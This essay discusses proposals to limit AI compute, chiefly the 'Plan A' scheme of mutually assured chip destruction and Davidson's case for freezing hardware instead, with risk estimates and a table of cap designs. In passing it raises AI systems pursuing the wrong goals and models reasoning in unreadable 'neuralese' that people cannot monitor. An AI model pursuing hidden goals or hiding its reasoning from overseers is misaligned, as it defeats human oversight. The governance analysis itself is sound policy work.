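The AI Futures Project addresses this danger in a supplement and through "mutually assured compute destruction", according to the blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted messages. A country that broke the agreement could therefore expect to lose its chips before it gained much from them.

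The scenario also argues that progress is safer when it comes from more compute rather than better algorithms, as long as both sides can destroy the chips. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in readable text. With less, they might need designs that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Davidson accepts that this is a big advantage of having more compute.

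According to a reply defending the plan, posted under the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement. If the same rule about speed holds, an intelligence explosion in such a project would be about 11 times slower than in 2030. On these estimates, the greater danger is a government that openly or secretly uses its legal chips for forbidden work.

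Davidson doubts that the threat of destruction would work against such a government. Other countries would have to detect the breach within days, and the violator might first have tampered with the monitoring equipment. It could copy its models and algorithms out of the data centres before an attack, or send troops to defend the buildings. A third AI power would make enforcement even harder. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, neither could stop Europe alone, and China and Europe could break the agreement together.

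Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's chips, since it would lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that keeps the peace under nuclear deterrence would here make countries reluctant to punish the violator.

The country that kept its word might even fall further behind. In the scenario's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's active compute and China has 20 per cent. Of the chips in storage, which the threat doesn't reach, the United States has 80 per cent and China has 8 per cent. If the United States cheated and China responded by destroying both countries' active chips, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

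A government's threat to destroy chips would also have to cover factories and robots, because robots could soon make new chips in any factories that survived. By the late 2030s, these targets could make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to bombing data centres.

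Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could attack automatically when they detected a breach. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, and governments would be trusting AI with weapons as part of an agreement meant to control AI. Neither country seems likely to accept that. The threat would probably be most credible in the early years, when carrying it out would do the least economic damage, and least credible in the late 2030s, when the stock of chips would be largest.

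### Limiting hardware first

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach. Governments would ban building new chips and chip factories, then let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, it would release much less computing power.

The case for starting this way is that governments could change course. They could allow more chips if they found they couldn't make software-driven models safe, although building the chips would take time. If they started with Plan A and found they couldn't detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy data centres that companies and voters depended on. The EU has a milder form of the same problem with the carbon allowances already in firms' accounts.

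But software progress is also hard to reverse, because researchers can't unlearn an algorithm. Secret projects could steal new methods and run them on hidden chips, so they would be less far behind under a hardware ban. Davidson proposes better security, algorithms that work only with huge amounts of compute, and software that runs badly on chips outside approved projects. Nobody knows whether developers could find such algorithms.

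Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up with the United States in both chips and algorithms, which would matter a great deal if the agreement collapsed into a race. Davidson still calls the plan's basic logic sound and is unsure which approach is safer. The disagreement is largely about whether the agreement would last. If it would, the extra compute is useful for safety research and for running models that people can understand, but it is a liability if the agreement is unlikely to last.

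### Whether speed is the main danger

A faster explosion leaves people less time to notice that an AI system is pursuing the wrong goals. But the danger also depends on how much they know about alignment when the explosion starts, and they should learn a lot in several years of slower progress. An explosion in 2037 might therefore be much faster than one in 2030 and still be safer. The explosion also wouldn't have to run at full speed, though countries racing each other would have little reason to hold back.

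The level of risk without the plan also matters. Davidson notes that if an explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. If the risk is only 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could make things far worse.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent without the plan, 10 per cent if the plan holds until 2040, and 80 per cent if it breaks down. The plan then reduces the overall risk if the chance of a breakdown is below 57 per cent. If the three risks are instead 10, 5 and 40 per cent, in the same order, the chance of a breakdown has to be below 14 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why people who agree about the chips can disagree about the plan. Those who think the present course is very dangerous can accept a higher chance of a breakdown than those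 who think it fairly safe.

### Which cap each design needs

If a cap on compute use collapses, a developer can do training runs as large as its existing chips allow. A cap on hardware loses its effect more slowly, because companies still have to build more chips after a government repeals the cap.

| Design | What can build up | Cap it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances that expire each year | Idle chips | Use, and hardware if the cap might collapse |
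| Allowances that firms can bank | Idle chips and saved allowances | Use and hardware |
| Hardware permits alone | Chips | Hardware and use |
| A limit on research's share of compute | Chips, which also raise the limit | Use and hardware |
| Plan A | Chips and banned algorithms | Use, and a ceiling on the total stock of hardware |
| Davidson's freeze on hardware | Algorithms | Hardware, and use for AI research |

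A national government with dependable courts could reasonably begin by capping use alone. This would avoid leaving hospitals, universities and small companies short of chips, and the government could add hardware permits later if idle chips began to accumulate. But members can leave an international agreement, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. In that case a hardware cap is worth the shortages, because it limits what a departing country could do in the first few months after leaving.

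The hardware cap should limit the total number of chips each country or company owns. Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year would let production grow 64-fold in three years. A cap on the total would still let companies replace worn-out chips and let governments approve more when safety research needed them.

The cap should also apply from the day the government announces it. Each developer could receive permits for the chips it already owned and need a new permit for every later purchase. Developers would object to a rule that applied before it became law, but without it they could stockpile chips before the limit began, as refrigerant importers did in 2021.
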